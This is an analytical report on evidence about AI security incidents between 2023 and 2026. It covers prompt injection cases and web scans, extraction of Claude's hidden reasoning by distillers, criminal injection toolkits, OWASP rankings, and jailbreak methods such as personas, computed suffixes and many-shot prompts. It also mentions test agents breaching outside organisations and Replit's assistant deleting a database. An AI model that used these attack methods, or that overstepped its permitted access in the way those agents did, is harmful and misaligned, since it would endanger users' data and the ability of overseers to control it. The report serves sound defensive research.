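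A model's reasoning is particularly useful to anyone trying to copy the model, because it contains the steps that led to an answer. Anthropic tries to keep Claude's full reasoning hidden. It alleges that Alibaba, the Chinese company behind the Qwen models, got around this by adding to each request an instruction that made Claude write out its reasoning before answering. Anthropic attributes to Alibaba more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026, peaking at nearly 3 million a day.

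Moonshot, another Chinese developer, allegedly used a different method. Claude returned a coded reference to its reasoning in place of the text. Moonshot saved the reference, opened a new session and got Claude to turn it back into the full reasoning.

Anthropic also says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as their own models' work. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests in ten days. Some requests contained working passwords and companies' internal documents, and the customers probably didn't know that these had gone to an American company. Anthropic competes with both companies, but if its allegations are true, their customers have reason to complain regardless of whether Anthropic does.

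Copying of this kind is less clearly an attack. Anthropic calls distillation illicit when it is covert, on an industrial scale and without permission, and says it usually depends on fake accounts, stolen payment cards or stolen keys. Few people would object to calling the theft of a key an attack. But a laboratory could open accounts in its own name, pay for every answer and train on the answers in violation of the terms of service. That looks more like a breach of contract than an attack, because the model would have done what it does for any customer, and nobody would have entered a server or taken the model's parameters.

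A sceptic could add that developers trained their own models on text and pictures, often without the makers' consent, which is why some artists use Nightshade. Kiribuchi and colleagues' test of whether the owner gave permission draws a clear line, but it doesn't show how much harm copying a model does. Anthropic argues that the public should care mainly because a copied model lacks the original's safeguards and so may be easier to misuse.

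Any comparison by volume depends heavily on whether unauthorised copying counts as misuse or as an attack, because it adds well over 150 million exchanges in a few months of 2026 to whichever side includes it. That number does not measure how many people came to harm.

### What developers can't see

Each developer sees only its own users, and attackers often use more than one company's models. The October edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an influence operation, probably Russian, that had ChatGPT write prompts apparently meant for another company's video generator. OpenAI could see the prompts but not what the operation did with them. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) adds that attackers may use different models at different points in their work.

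A network of dating apps that Anthropic found in April 2026 divided its work among three models. Claude played more than 4,700 invented people, who talked to at least 25,000 users in two weeks. Another model suggested replies for the real people whom the operator paid to make the apps seem genuine, and a third produced profile pictures. Claude's instructions looked like those of an ordinary role-play service, so a company that saw only those instructions would have had little reason to suspect that users thought they were talking to real people.

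Developers can't see what people do with open-weight models on their own computers. Zhang and colleagues point out that running a model this way requires no account or key and leaves no record with a provider, and that modest further training can weaken or remove the model's refusals. Criminals who expect a ban have a good reason to work this way. The published reports therefore probably understate misuse, but nobody knows by how much.

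Developers also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says that the cases in its 2026 report "aren't typical misuse" and that it selected the most notable and novel ones. Such a selection can show that serious misuse took place and that new kinds appeared in 2025, but not what share of all harm came from misuse. The developers don't total victims' losses either, so those losses can't be compared with the losses from stolen keys or tampered packages.

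By 2026 it was also less safe to assume that misuse happens through normal accounts. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking criminal who planted instructions in an AI company's automated testing system, causing it to reveal the company's access keys for several providers' models. The criminal used the stolen keys to continue attacking that company and others, and tried similar methods on about thirty AI companies in four days. The misuse in this operation depended on both prompt injection and stolen model access.

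## Were the 2025 attacks the work of criminals or researchers?

Anthropic's 2026 report describes a Russian-speaking criminal who made an AI company's testing system reveal its keys. Researchers had been demonstrating the method since 2023. The three views disagree first about whether other criminals were already using it in 2025. If they were, hijacked assistants did real harm that year. If only researchers were using it, the hijackings were a serious warning, and the known harm came from stolen keys, tampered packages and misuse.

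Publications on prompt injection often mix criminal attacks with researchers' demonstrations. *Multimodal Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) includes two attacks that researchers staged in its section on real-world instances: a poisoned document that made ChatGPT leak data at the Black Hat security conference, and the calendar attack on Google's Gemini.

### Sorting the cases

The table below sorts seventeen cases from 2023 to 2025 by these rules:

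- **Demonstration:** the people who carried out the attack wanted to reveal a weakness, or the owner had invited them to try. This includes researchers who found a stranger's exposed data and reported it.
- **Malicious attempt:** someone set out to steal, defraud or spy, and acted against a real target or a decoy that looked like one. Nobody has confirmed that a victim lost anything.
- **Malicious attack with confirmed loss:** the victim, or someone with direct access to the records, reports that the attacker took money, data or paid services. The amount may be unknown.

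| Route | Demonstration | Malicious attempt | Malicious attack with confirmed loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to the model | Bing Chat web pages (2023); Slack AI (2024); Freysa contest (2024); EchoLeak (2025); calendar attack on Google Assistant (2025); GitHub issue read through MCP (2025) | Scam advertisement with hidden instructions (2025) | None |
| Keys, accounts, servers and packages | DeepSeek database (2025) | postmark-mcp (2025); searches for open servers that reached Pillar Security's decoys (2025) | Ultralytics (2024); Storm-2139 (2024); aixbt (2025) |
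| Misuse of a working model | None | UTA0388 phishing (2025) | Fake video call (2024); Claude Code extortion (2025); GTG-1002 (2025) |

These cases are a selection, so the number in each cell means little. The rule for confirmed loss is also fairly generous. Only Anthropic has confirmed GTG-1002's intrusions, and requiring a second source would move that case to the middle column.

The GitHub case shows how easily a demonstration can be mistaken for a crime. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) lists the attack among six prompt injections that people demonstrated against real systems, although Help Net Security's account reads like a report of a theft. In another of the six, a command-line assistant leaked data after inspecting a spreadsheet in which one cell held the whole instruction.

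The theft from the bot aixbt is hard to classify, mainly because its row in the table is disputed. It belongs with keys and accounts if, as reported, the thief got in through the dashboard. In that case, any order came from the bot's own control panel, and the bot didn't mistake a stranger's text for an instruction. Brodt and colleagues instead treat the loss as a theft by prompt, which would fill the empty cell at the top right.

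It is unclear whether anyone lost anything to postmark-mcp. Anyone who sent a message through the malicious version had a copy of it stolen, but neither of Help Net Security's accounts identifies a user, and some people who install a new package are only testing it. Someone could reasonably assume that a working theft tool offered for public sale or download stole something, and move it one column to the right. That would strengthen the case for ordinary security failures and leave the top row unchanged.

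In 2025, criminals and spies were behind most of the known cases of stolen access, tampered packages and misuse, while researchers were behind nearly all the known prompt injections.

### Instructions planted on web pages

Published cases could miss a lot of criminal activity, so several groups have searched for attacks directly. They can find instructions planted on public web pages even if no victim notices the attack.

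Google's researchers searched Common Crawl, a public archive that saves two to three billion web pages a month. They looked for phrases typical of prompt injection, such as orders to ignore earlier instructions. Early tests mostly turned up articles and research papers about prompt injection, so they had Gemini judge whether each passage fitted the page around it. People then checked the results.

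Many of the remaining instructions were pranks, requests about how to summarise the page, attempts to promote a business or warnings to AI agents to stay away. One site tried to lure agents to a page that never finished loading. A small number of instructions were meant to steal data, and others told the agent to delete all the files on its user's machine. Most of these looked like experiments or pranks by individual site owners. Google found no significant number of attacks that used the data-theft methods researchers had published in 2025, and concluded that attackers had not yet used that research at scale.

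Google also repeated the search on several editions of the archive and found that malicious instructions increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It doesn't say how many malicious instructions it found, so the increase could have been from 50 to 66 or from 5,000 to 6,600. It also doesn't say what share of all planted instructions it judged malicious.

Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues (2026) do give counts in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They searched 1.2 billion addresses from the October 2025 edition of the same archive for 3,963 phrases, and two reviewers checked the matches, often in groups of similar ones. They confirmed planted instructions on 9,676 pages, or about eight in every million. Including those found through Censys and Shodan, which are search engines for internet-connected machines, they collected 15,387 instructions.

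| Apparent aim | Instructions | Hosts (sites or servers) |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the model's work, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Stop the reuse of personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Reveal that a visitor is a bot | 3,096 | 245 |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, site or job candidate | 1,521 | 139 |
| Steal information | 13 | 10 |

An instruction can have more than one aim, so the rows add up to more than the total. Khodayari and colleagues class disruption as offensive and the next two aims as defensive. That division is debatable, because a site owner who tells a visiting program to output random numbers may only want it to stop copying the site. About 81% of the instructions from the archive were in material that the sites' operators had published. Only 2% were in comments and other user posts, where a stranger could most easily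 attack a site's readers.

Attempts to steal information made up fewer than one in a thousand. Of these 13 attempts, nine were requests for the model's system prompt and four were requests for secrets.

*Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, takes a more alarming view of similar material. It says that criminals are actively using indirect prompt injection. It gives percentages from the company's own monitoring data, but not the number of pages they are based on or the overall share judged malicious. The most common aim was producing irrelevant output (28.6%), which Unit 42 itself rates as low in severity and describes as playful or protective. Destroying data (14.2%) and getting past a model that moderates content (9.5%) were the next most common.

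Unit 42 rates severity by what an instruction was meant to do, because defenders can rarely see whether an attack worked. A one-line comment instructing a model to delete its database therefore counts as critical, although Unit 42 doesn't report that any agent obeyed. Another site carried an instruction for visiting models to print the word "cabbage" five million times.

Some of the cases look criminal. The clearest is the scam advertisement in the table, which Unit 42 reported in December 2025. The page sold "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. Its code contained instructions for any AI system reviewing advertisements to approve the page. The page's author repeated these instructions in many forms, such as shrinking the text to nothing, printing it white on white or assembling it only after the page had loaded, and labelled the methods in the code. Two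 other sites contained instructions for AI agents to send $5,000 to an account at a payment service. The advertisement counts only as an attempt, because Unit 42 says it knows of no confirmed case in which an attack like this fooled a working ad checker.

The security firm Forcepoint found ten more sets of instructions on live websites, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents*. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* describes the web as "slowly but surely filling up" with traps for agents. The evidence for this is weak, since only eight pages in a million had such instructions, and many of those were put there to keep scrapers away.

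Job applicants also hide instructions in their résumés, hoping a screening model will favour them. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) found that about 60% of these instructions combined several techniques and about 28% simply stated what the applicant wanted. All were in readable language, unlike the odd strings of characters that academic researchers find by using a program to search for whatever works best. These applicants are neither researchers nor criminals in the usual sense, and their behaviour suggests that many people who try prompt injection want a small personal advantage.

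However, web scans can't cover private email, calendars or shared documents, and Google's archive also lacks most social media. Someone who wanted one company's secrets would have little reason to put the instructions on a public page.

### What Lakera saw in late 2025

Lakera, which sells the AI security product Lakera Guard, studied attacks over 30 days in the last quarter of 2025. Its *Q4 2025 AI Agent Security Trends* reports that nearly 60% of the attacks were attempts to extract the system prompt.

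People were already extracting chatbots' instructions in 2023. Users did it to Bing Chat, and *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) records that someone extracted the full instructions of Snapchat's My AI that year. The motive may have changed since then, because an agent's instructions can describe its tools and the limits on its actions, which would help someone plan a further attack.

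Many attackers asked the model to imagine a situation in which revealing its configuration would be normal, such as a developer's review or a training course. Others hid the request inside text that looked like data. The second most common aim was to get restricted content by presenting it as something to evaluate, summarise or act out. Some people only tested how the model refused, which Lakera interprets as reconnaissance.

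Lakera also found that indirect attacks needed fewer attempts than direct ones. It attributes this to early filters working less well when the harmful instruction arrives in a document or web page instead of the user's message. That fits what happened with EchoLeak and Bing Chat.

The study is much weaker evidence about who the attackers were. Lakera describes the data on its download page as production traffic, meaning attacks on applications in real use, but says in its article on the findings that the data also include attacks from Gandalf: Agent Breaker, a hacking game it runs. Attacking the models is how people play the game. If its levels reward players for extracting instructions, some of the 60% reflects the game's design. Players may also repeat a direct attack many times for fun, which would make indirect attacks look more efficient by comparison.

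Lakera doesn't separate the two sources in its summary of the results. Even the customer traffic probably includes tests by customers' own staff. Lakera also benefits if companies believe that agents are under attack. Its data can show which methods people try, but not that criminals used them.

### Criminal tools for prompt injection

Better evidence of criminal interest appeared in the summer of 2026. *Notes from Underground*, by the email security company Proofpoint, describes tools advertised on closed criminal forums at prices starting around $150 a month. The tools generated emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages containing hidden instructions for AI agents.

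The email tool wrote an ordinary-looking request and added hidden white text on a white background. The PDF tool produced what looked like a standard confidentiality agreement, but the file also contained an instruction telling an agent to send out every spreadsheet it could find. Proofpoint doubted whether an agent would process the part of the file that contained the instruction.

The calendar tool looks more practical. It disguised the instructions as a meeting agenda and sent them in an invitation, which the victim's calendar added automatically. An assistant that summarised the calendar might upload data to the attacker and then delete the instructions. Researchers had attacked Google Assistant through calendar invitations about a year earlier. Sellers were also planning to put instructions in online advertisements, including in image descriptions, so that an agent could pick them up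 on an otherwise legitimate site.

All this shows preparation. An advertisement shows that someone expects a tool to sell, but not that anyone has bought it or that it works. Proofpoint calls the techniques experimental and says that most reporting on prompt injection still comes from research and speculation. Underhill (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, dates Proofpoint's findings to July 2026 and adds that the company had not established that exploitation was widespread.

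The market still matters for the comparison with 2025 because criminals with no skill in prompt injection can rent a tool, much as they could buy ransomware written with Claude. But if sellers were still testing such basic tools in mid-2026, large numbers of criminals were probably not using better ones in 2025.

### Why there were so few confirmed victims

One explanation, which Proofpoint favours but calls speculation, is that attackers had easier methods. Proofpoint thinks deceiving people still works so well that criminals have had too little reason to change. A thief can also test a stolen key at once and sell it the same day, whereas a planted instruction may fail without the attacker learning why.

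Tests by Khodayari and colleagues support this. In 5,200 trials, 13 models processed pages with planted instructions. Smaller models that received the page as plain text complied most often, at 8%. Compliance fell to about 1% or less when the model could see the page's structure. Most of these instructions were crude, and a careful attacker would do better, but the results help explain why criminals didn't rush to use planted instructions.

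A lack of vulnerable targets or skill is a weaker explanation. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (2026) cites an earlier test in which 31 of 36 real applications were susceptible to prompt injection. The successful demonstrations were also not especially complicated. *SoK* (2026), a survey that breaks attacks down into basic techniques, found no more than three techniques in any of the thirteen named incidents it examined, which were disclosed between 2024 and 2026. The attack on Slack AI, for example, needed only an instruction and a fake error message.

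The other explanation is that attacks succeeded and victims couldn't see them. EchoLeak would have left almost no visible sign, and the calendar tool has the agent remove the evidence. Proofpoint's PDF passed unnoticed through VirusTotal, which checks files with many antivirus programs. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* warns that skilled attackers' successes may never become public. Such cases can come to light indirectly. The account of an AI company's stolen keys in Anthropic's 2026 report comes from Anthropic's investigation into misuse of its own models, not from the company that lost the keys.

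An attack that victims can't see stays secret only if the attacker does nothing to reveal it. An extortionist has to tell the victim about the theft, and a fraudster who moves money leaves an account short. Undetected attacks are therefore more plausible in espionage, or in data theft for private sale, than in most ordinary crime.

Unnoticed attacks also can't explain why so few people seem to have tried. The web scans could detect planted instructions whether or not the instructions worked, and very few of those detected were meant to steal data. Proofpoint, whose business is finding malicious email, hadn't seen hidden instructions used regularly or on a large scale. The better explanation for the scarcity of bulk attacks is that criminals had easier methods. The evidence gives much weaker grounds for ruling out a few targeted thefts. The scans depended on recognising familiar phrases, and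 the EchoLeak email contained none because it read like a normal business request.

It's also possible that many criminals tried and that defences stopped them. Companies that run assistants are in the best position to find out. They could record which outside text an assistant retrieved, who had sent it, what the assistant did next and which addresses it contacted. A later search of those records could separate the explanations:

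| What the search finds | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| Few planted instructions in email and documents | Attackers preferred other methods |
| Many planted instructions, followed by private data going to outside addresses | Victims missed successful attacks |
| Many planted instructions, but no data going out | Attackers tried, and the model or another defence stopped them |

Microsoft could check whether anyone exploited EchoLeak in the months before it was fixed. If it still has the records, it could search them for answers in which Copilot put a company's information into an image address. Microsoft has said it has no evidence of exploitation, but that statement would be more convincing if it also published which records it searched and how far back they went.

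Firms that investigate break-ins could also report, for each data theft, whether an AI assistant had access to the stolen files and whether they found out how the thief got them. If unexplained thefts were clearly more common at companies with such assistants than at similar companies without them, prompt injection would be a plausible cause.

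## Do the rising counts show more attacks or more reporting?

Lists of publicly known attacks on generative AI tend to have more entries for 2025 than for earlier years. If the increase comes from more active attackers, it supports the view that hijacked agents were the main change. But the lists would also grow if more researchers looked for weaknesses or more people collected the results. The same problem applies to the other two views, because some lists also include leaks, misuse and mistakes.

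### The 36 cases, year by year

Brodt and colleagues offer the most detailed evidence of a trend, because they recorded which of their seven stages each attack went through. The table counts their cases by year. It shows 2025 and January 2026 both separately and together, because Brodt and colleagues combine them.

| Period | Cases | Four or more stages | Share | 95% interval | Filed under coding assistants |
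|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3 | 0 | 0% | 0–56% | 0 |
| 2024 | 12 | 7 | 58% | 32–81% | 0 |
| 2025 | 17 | 13 | 76% | 53–90% | 7 |
| January 2026 | 4 | 2 | 50% | 15–85% | 0 |
| 2025 and January 2026 | 21 | 15 | 71% | 50–86% | 7 |

The share of elaborate attacks appears to climb steeply, but the samples are small. The table uses Wilson intervals, a standard way to show how uncertain a share is when it comes from a few cases. If x of n cases have some feature, p is x/n and z is 1.96, the interval is:

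(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

For 2024, when the count was 7 of 12 cases, the interval is 0.563 ± 0.244, or about 32% to 81%. The interval for 2025 and January 2026 together is about 50% to 86%. Because the intervals overlap widely, the real share could have risen a lot or not at all. If two more of the 2024 attacks had gone through four stages, that year's share would have been 75%, higher than the share for the later period.

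Three cases from 2023 are too few for a baseline. If Brodt and colleagues had counted Greshake and colleagues' tests on mock assistants, one in three of the 2023 attacks would have been elaborate.

The formula also assumes a random sample, whereas Brodt and colleagues chose prominent cases. In 2023 a researcher could become well known by making a chatbot follow an instruction on a web page. By 2025 many people had done that, and an attack needed an extra feature, such as a way to spread, to attract attention. The attacks on a list of prominent cases would therefore become more elaborate even if the typical attack stayed the same.

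The dates mostly show when someone published an attack. Eight of the 17 cases from 2025 are dated August, the month of the Black Hat and DEF CON security conferences, where researchers often present new work. The list puts EchoLeak in June 2025, but Aim Labs had reported it to Microsoft in January.

The paper's own totals are also inconsistent. It gives the number of attacks with four or more stages as at least 21 in the abstract and at least 15 in the introduction, but its table of stages by period adds up to 22. For 2024, it gives both five and six as the number of cases with persistence, and both two and three as the number of attacks that reached five stages. Recounting the individual entries gives 22, five and three, respectively. These differences are too small to affect the comparison much.

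The change in targets is clearer. Brodt and colleagues put none of their 15 cases from before 2025 in the coding assistant category, but 7 of their 17 from 2025. The intervals for these shares, 0% to 20% and 22% to 64%, don't overlap. Randomly shuffling the 32 cases between the two periods would put all seven coding assistant cases in 2025 only about once in 170 tries.

This result depends somewhat on how they sorted the cases. They put an attack that spreads between coding assistants under worms, and two attacks on the programming agent Devin under general agents. Including these would raise the 2025 figure to 10 of 17. Greshake and colleagues also attacked GitHub Copilot in 2023, in a study listed under browsers and search. Including that attack would make the earlier figure 1 of 15, and the increase to 10 of 17 would still be large.

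The shift probably reflects a real change in the products available to attack. It doesn't show that attacks became more common, since researchers may have moved to newer and more interesting targets.

### What OWASP's rankings measure

OWASP's lists of risks to applications built on language models cover much of the same period. *The OWASP Top 10 for LLMs 2025*, by Manjesh S., compares the first list, published in 2023, with the next edition, which it labels 2024. The table adds the 2026 edition.

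| Risk | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Excessive agency | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Supply chain | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Data and model poisoning | 3 (training data only) | 4 | 5 |
| Unbounded consumption (overloading a model, running up its costs or copying it) | 4 and 10 (as denial of service and model theft) | 10 | 6 |
| Misinformation | 9 (as overreliance) | 9 | 7 |
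| Hidden context exposure | Not listed | 7 (as system prompt leakage) | 8 |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses (flaws in how an application stores and retrieves text) | Not listed | 8 | 9 |
| Improper output handling | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| Insecure plugin design | 7 | Not listed | Not listed |

A risk's rank can change because its definition changed, as when OWASP merged denial of service and model theft into one entry. A risk can also grow and still fall down the list. Improper output handling dropped from second to tenth, even though OWASP had widened it to cover programs that automatically load links in a model's answer, the route EchoLeak used to send data out. Advait Patel, who created an OWASP security tool, told the software security company ReversingLabs that the entry fell because the risks above it had become more urgent.

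The 2025 edition came out in late 2024, so it reflects what practitioners feared before the year began. Only the 2026 edition could reflect what happened in 2025, and it was the first to use a large set of incident data. Steve Wilson, the list's founder, said in OWASP's announcement (2026) that the project had tested experts' views against thousands of real incidents.

*OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), by Invicti, which sells application security software, reports that OWASP collected 7,714 records, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. A vote by practitioners counted for three-quarters of the final ranking and the incident data for one-quarter. ReversingLabs adds that the records came from public vulnerability databases and a database of harm caused by AI, and that OWASP built classifiers to read and sort them.

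OWASP gave the vote more weight so that one unusual or badly recorded year couldn't overturn the judgment of hundreds of specialists. Prompt injection came first in the vote, but it would have ranked outside the top ten on incident counts alone.

The weights don't fully explain why prompt injection stayed first. Suppose OWASP had awarded ten points for first place in each ranking, nine for second and so on, with none for a risk outside the top ten. Prompt injection would score 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 0 = 7.5. A risk that came second in both rankings would score 9 and overtake it. Sensitive information disclosure may have been such a risk, since Invicti calls it the one entry on which the vote and the data fully agree.

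OWASP must therefore have combined the rankings in some other way, perhaps by using each risk's share of the vote, so that a large win counted for more than a narrow one. Invicti attributes prompt injection's top place mainly to OWASP's belief that strong defences keep the incident count down, whereas ReversingLabs says the weighting determined every final position. In either case, practitioners put prompt injection first based on their judgment, so the ranking doesn't measure how often it happened.

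### What each kind of record counts

OWASP's explanation for the low count depends on what gets into the databases. Four kinds of record are common, and any of them can grow without a single additional attack:

| Record | What one entry represents | What can raise the count | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident database | An event that someone reported | More press coverage, automatic collection or looser rules on what qualifies | Attacks that victims hide or never notice |
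| CVE list | A known flaw in a piece of software | More products and more people testing them | Most stolen keys, passwords and misuse |
| Security advisory | A software maker's notice about a flaw | Frequent releases and careful maintainers | Flaws that the maker fixes quietly or doesn't know about |
| Bug bounty reports | A flaw that someone reported in the hope of a reward | Higher rewards, or a decision to include AI products | Flaws that criminals keep to themselves |

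EchoLeak, a vulnerability disclosed in 2025, has a CVE number but no known victim. DeepSeek's database let anyone read users' chats that same year, but a missing password on a company's own server doesn't normally get a CVE number. A criminal's use of a working model to write ransom notes doesn't normally get one either. A count of CVEs would therefore miss much of the evidence for both ordinary security failures and misuse.

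Incident databases have broader coverage, though some use "incident" very loosely. *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, a public dataset, includes real attacks, published flaws, researchers' demonstrations and reproducible results from security tests. It also has an entry for each test in garak, a scanner that checks models for known weaknesses, so its total counts attack methods as well as actual attacks.

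*GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents* was announced with 7,725 entries, only 11 more than the 7,714 in OWASP's collection, but neither Invicti nor ReversingLabs connects the two. If OWASP drew on this dataset or a similar one, many of the "incidents" it counted had no victims.

The dataset's maintainers try to remove duplicates. Their program merges entries that share a CVE number, source or web address, or that have similar titles and dates within a year of each other. But two articles about one attack can have different addresses and headlines, and some don't mention a CVE number. Widely covered attacks are therefore more likely to appear twice. Each entry has a category such as "real-world" or "research", so anyone comparing years can at least leave out research demonstrations.

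Security advisories are more specific, but they reveal little about attackers. OWASP's June 2026 report on agents ranked projects by number of advisories. According to Help Net Security, the top five had 118 in all. n8n had nearly half of them, followed by Claude Code, AutoGPT (15), Dify (13) and Roo-Code (11). These totals cover each project's whole history, so they can't show whether 2025 was worse than 2024.

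Frequent releases can also raise the totals, because each one may introduce a flaw or come with the announcement of a fix. Seven projects in the same survey issued updates at least once a day, and one averaged a release every eight hours.

Bug bounty counts depend even more on the company's decisions. If a company starts paying for reports about its chatbot in 2025, it may go from no reports to dozens in a year even though the chatbot is no easier to attack. Doubling the reward could also bring in more reports. A bounty total is more informative alongside the number of products covered, the number of people testing them and the share of reports that turned out to be valid.

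### Whether strong defences explain the low count

OWASP argues that security teams' efforts keep prompt injection out of the public record. This is reasonable for a collection of successful thefts, because a blocked attack leaves no theft to record.

It works less well for vulnerability databases, which supplied much of OWASP's data. These record flaws whether or not a criminal has exploited them. The people who defend a product find many of them, so more effort on defence could well produce more entries. Developers have fought SQL injection for over two decades and have a reliable defence against it, yet it remains one of the most common flaws in these databases.

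OWASP's argument also applies mainly to companies with experienced security teams. Many companies without such teams have connected models to their email and documents. If defences were keeping the count low, attackers should have succeeded more often against these companies, and some of those cases should have become public. But a small company may not notice or report a theft, so the lack of public cases is only moderate evidence against OWASP's explanation.

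Wilson himself thinks attackers are improving their prompt injections faster than models are learning to detect them, according to ReversingLabs. He could still be right about the defences if the controls around the model stop the injections it misses. But his view of the attackers makes it harder to argue that so few cases become public because the defences are strong.

The way OWASP sorted the records may explain more. When a hidden instruction makes a coding agent run a harmful command, the attack is a prompt injection, but it also involves excessive agency, and the flaw may appear in its CVE entry only as a way for an outsider to run code. If the classifiers gave each record one main category, they could have filed many prompt injections under other headings.

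OWASP's June report supports this. Help Net Security wrote that prompt injection links most of the incidents in the report. This is compatible with the low count in August if injection is often a step in an attack but incidents are seldom labeled as injection.

By contrast, the security firm Adversa AI claims that simple prompts caused 35% of real-world AI security incidents. Adversa AI sells protection against such attacks and used its own collection of cases, so its figure doesn't disprove OWASP's. But prompt injection can hardly cause a third of all incidents and also fall outside the top ten unless the two organisations define "incident" or "cause" differently.

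Strong defences probably account for part of the low count, but the choice of databases and the sorting of records are at least as likely to be responsible. OWASP could test this without knowing about secret attacks by labelling each record with every technique involved and counting again. If prompt injection then rose into the top five, for example, the original sorting would have hidden it. If it stayed near the bottom, OWASP would still need evidence that defences had blocked many attempts.

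### Incidents without an attacker

Some lists grow partly because they include mistakes by models. AIMultiple, a technology research site, has a catalogue of incidents involving AI agents from March 2016 to May 2026, and more than half of them are from 2025. This doesn't prove that attacks soared, because the largest category is false statements about real people or companies, such as invented accusations and fake legal citations, and most of these need no attacker.

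OWASP's data also mixes attacks with accidents. Practitioners ranked misinformation near the bottom in their vote, but it ranked near the top in the incident record, the widest disagreement on the list. Removing misinformation from the record would move prompt injection up by only one place, but several other categories also include accidents. According to Infosecurity Magazine, sensitive information disclosure typically begins when someone enters confidential data by mistake, and an agent stuck in a loop can run up a large bill without an attack.

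The category "excessive agency" covers damage from a model's errors as well as from attacks. The database that Replit's assistant deleted by mistake in 2025 belongs in a record of agent failures, but counting it as an attack would overstate the number of attacks that year.

OWASP used the Replit case to argue that companies shouldn't have separate teams for AI safety and AI security when a system acts on live data. This makes sense for prevention, but it makes incident counts harder to compare over time. A company that merges its two teams may also merge their incident logs, and its count of security incidents will then jump even if attacks don't increase.

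Some events in 2026 are harder to classify. OpenAI found that its own agents had broken into the model-sharing site Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during tests with faulty settings. Unlike Replit's accident, these were intrusions into other people's systems, so the victims could reasonably call them attacks. But they don't show that criminals had become more active.

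Anthropic's disclosure could be one incident or three, depending on whether a database counts announcements or victims. Either way, 2026 would look worse than 2025 for a reason unrelated to criminals or attacks on products in public use. A database can avoid much of this confusion by recording whether anyone intended harm, who that person was and whether the affected system was in normal use.

### Adjusting for growing use

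Even a perfect count of attacks would be a poor measure of the risk to each user. If twice as many companies use agents and the danger to each stays the same, the number of attacks will double. The total matters to the police and insurers, who deal with all the losses. A company deciding whether to buy an agent needs a rate, meaning the number of attacks divided by some measure of use.

Brodt and colleagues count 12 cases for 2024 and 17 for 2025, an increase of 42%. If use of the affected products grew by more than that, the number of published cases per user fell. Use of agents quite likely did grow that much. Jeremy London of Keeper Security told ReversingLabs that most applications were simple chat interfaces or single-step tools when OWASP drew up its first list, and that agents had become the norm by 2026.

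A published comparison of different uses shows how much a rate can change the picture. Help Net Security cites an analysis by the investment firm a16z in which coding was the leading business use of AI by nearly a factor of ten. Brodt and colleagues have seven cases for coding assistants in 2025 and three for enterprise assistants such as Microsoft 365 Copilot. Suppose that enterprise assistants are the next most common use and that coding is exactly ten times as common:

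| | Cases in 2025 | Relative use | Cases per unit of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding assistants | 7 | 10 | 0.7 |
| Enterprise assistants | 3 | 1 | 3 |

Coding assistants have more than twice as many cases as enterprise assistants but less than a quarter of the rate. If enterprise assistants are less common than the second-ranked use, the gap in rates is wider. Counting the worm and the two attacks on Devin as attacks on coding assistants would raise the coding assistants' rate only to 1. The calculation is rough, because a16z's comparison may not cover the same products or period as the list of attacks. It shows only that the target with the most published attacks is not necessarily the most dangerous to use.

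Another difficulty with dividing these cases by use is that nearly all of them are demonstrations, and a researcher needs only one copy of a product to show that it has a flaw, no matter how many people use it. The number of demonstrations probably depends more on how many researchers are looking and how many products they can test, while the number of criminal attacks depends more on how many people have something worth stealing. A rate per user is therefore much more meaningful for thefts than for demonstrations, but the public record has too few confirmed thefts by prompt injection to calculate one.

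The most useful comparison would apply the same method to every year. Google's repeated search for planted instructions comes close, but the increase it reported covers only a few months. The web archive Google used keeps its old editions, so researchers could run the same search on those from 2023 and 2024 and report malicious instructions per million pages. They would need to include phrases that were common in those years to avoid missing older attacks. The result wouldn't cover private email, but it couldn't be inflated by a busy conference season or a larger web.

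## Did the models become harder to exploit?

A count of attacks is also hard to interpret without knowing how well models resisted them. If models became much harder to exploit in 2025, that may be why criminals turned to stolen keys and tampered packages. If models stayed easy to exploit, criminals must have had other reasons. Jailbreaks and prompt injection need separate answers, because a defence against one may not stop the other.

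### What became of the early jailbreaks

In a persona jailbreak, the user asks the model to play a character who doesn't have to follow the model's rules. A computed suffix is text that a program finds by trial and error and adds to a forbidden request to make the model more likely to comply. Gradual persuasion starts with harmless questions and moves towards the forbidden request over many turns.

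Personas and computed suffixes both became prominent in 2023. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) cites "Do Anything Now", a 2023 persona, as a universal jailbreak, meaning one that gets detailed answers to the great majority of forbidden requests on a subject. Personas still worked in February 2025, when role play was among the most successful tactics in a public test, according to Anthropic's shorter account of the same research, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025).

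Computed suffixes have been less practical. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) note that one standard method takes 256,000 queries (500 rounds of 512) to produce a 20-token suffix. They call current methods like this unreliable and say skilled people routinely do better. According to Sharma and colleagues, a filter on the model's answers stops many of these attacks. It also works against many-shot jailbreaking, a 2024 method that uses a very long prompt.

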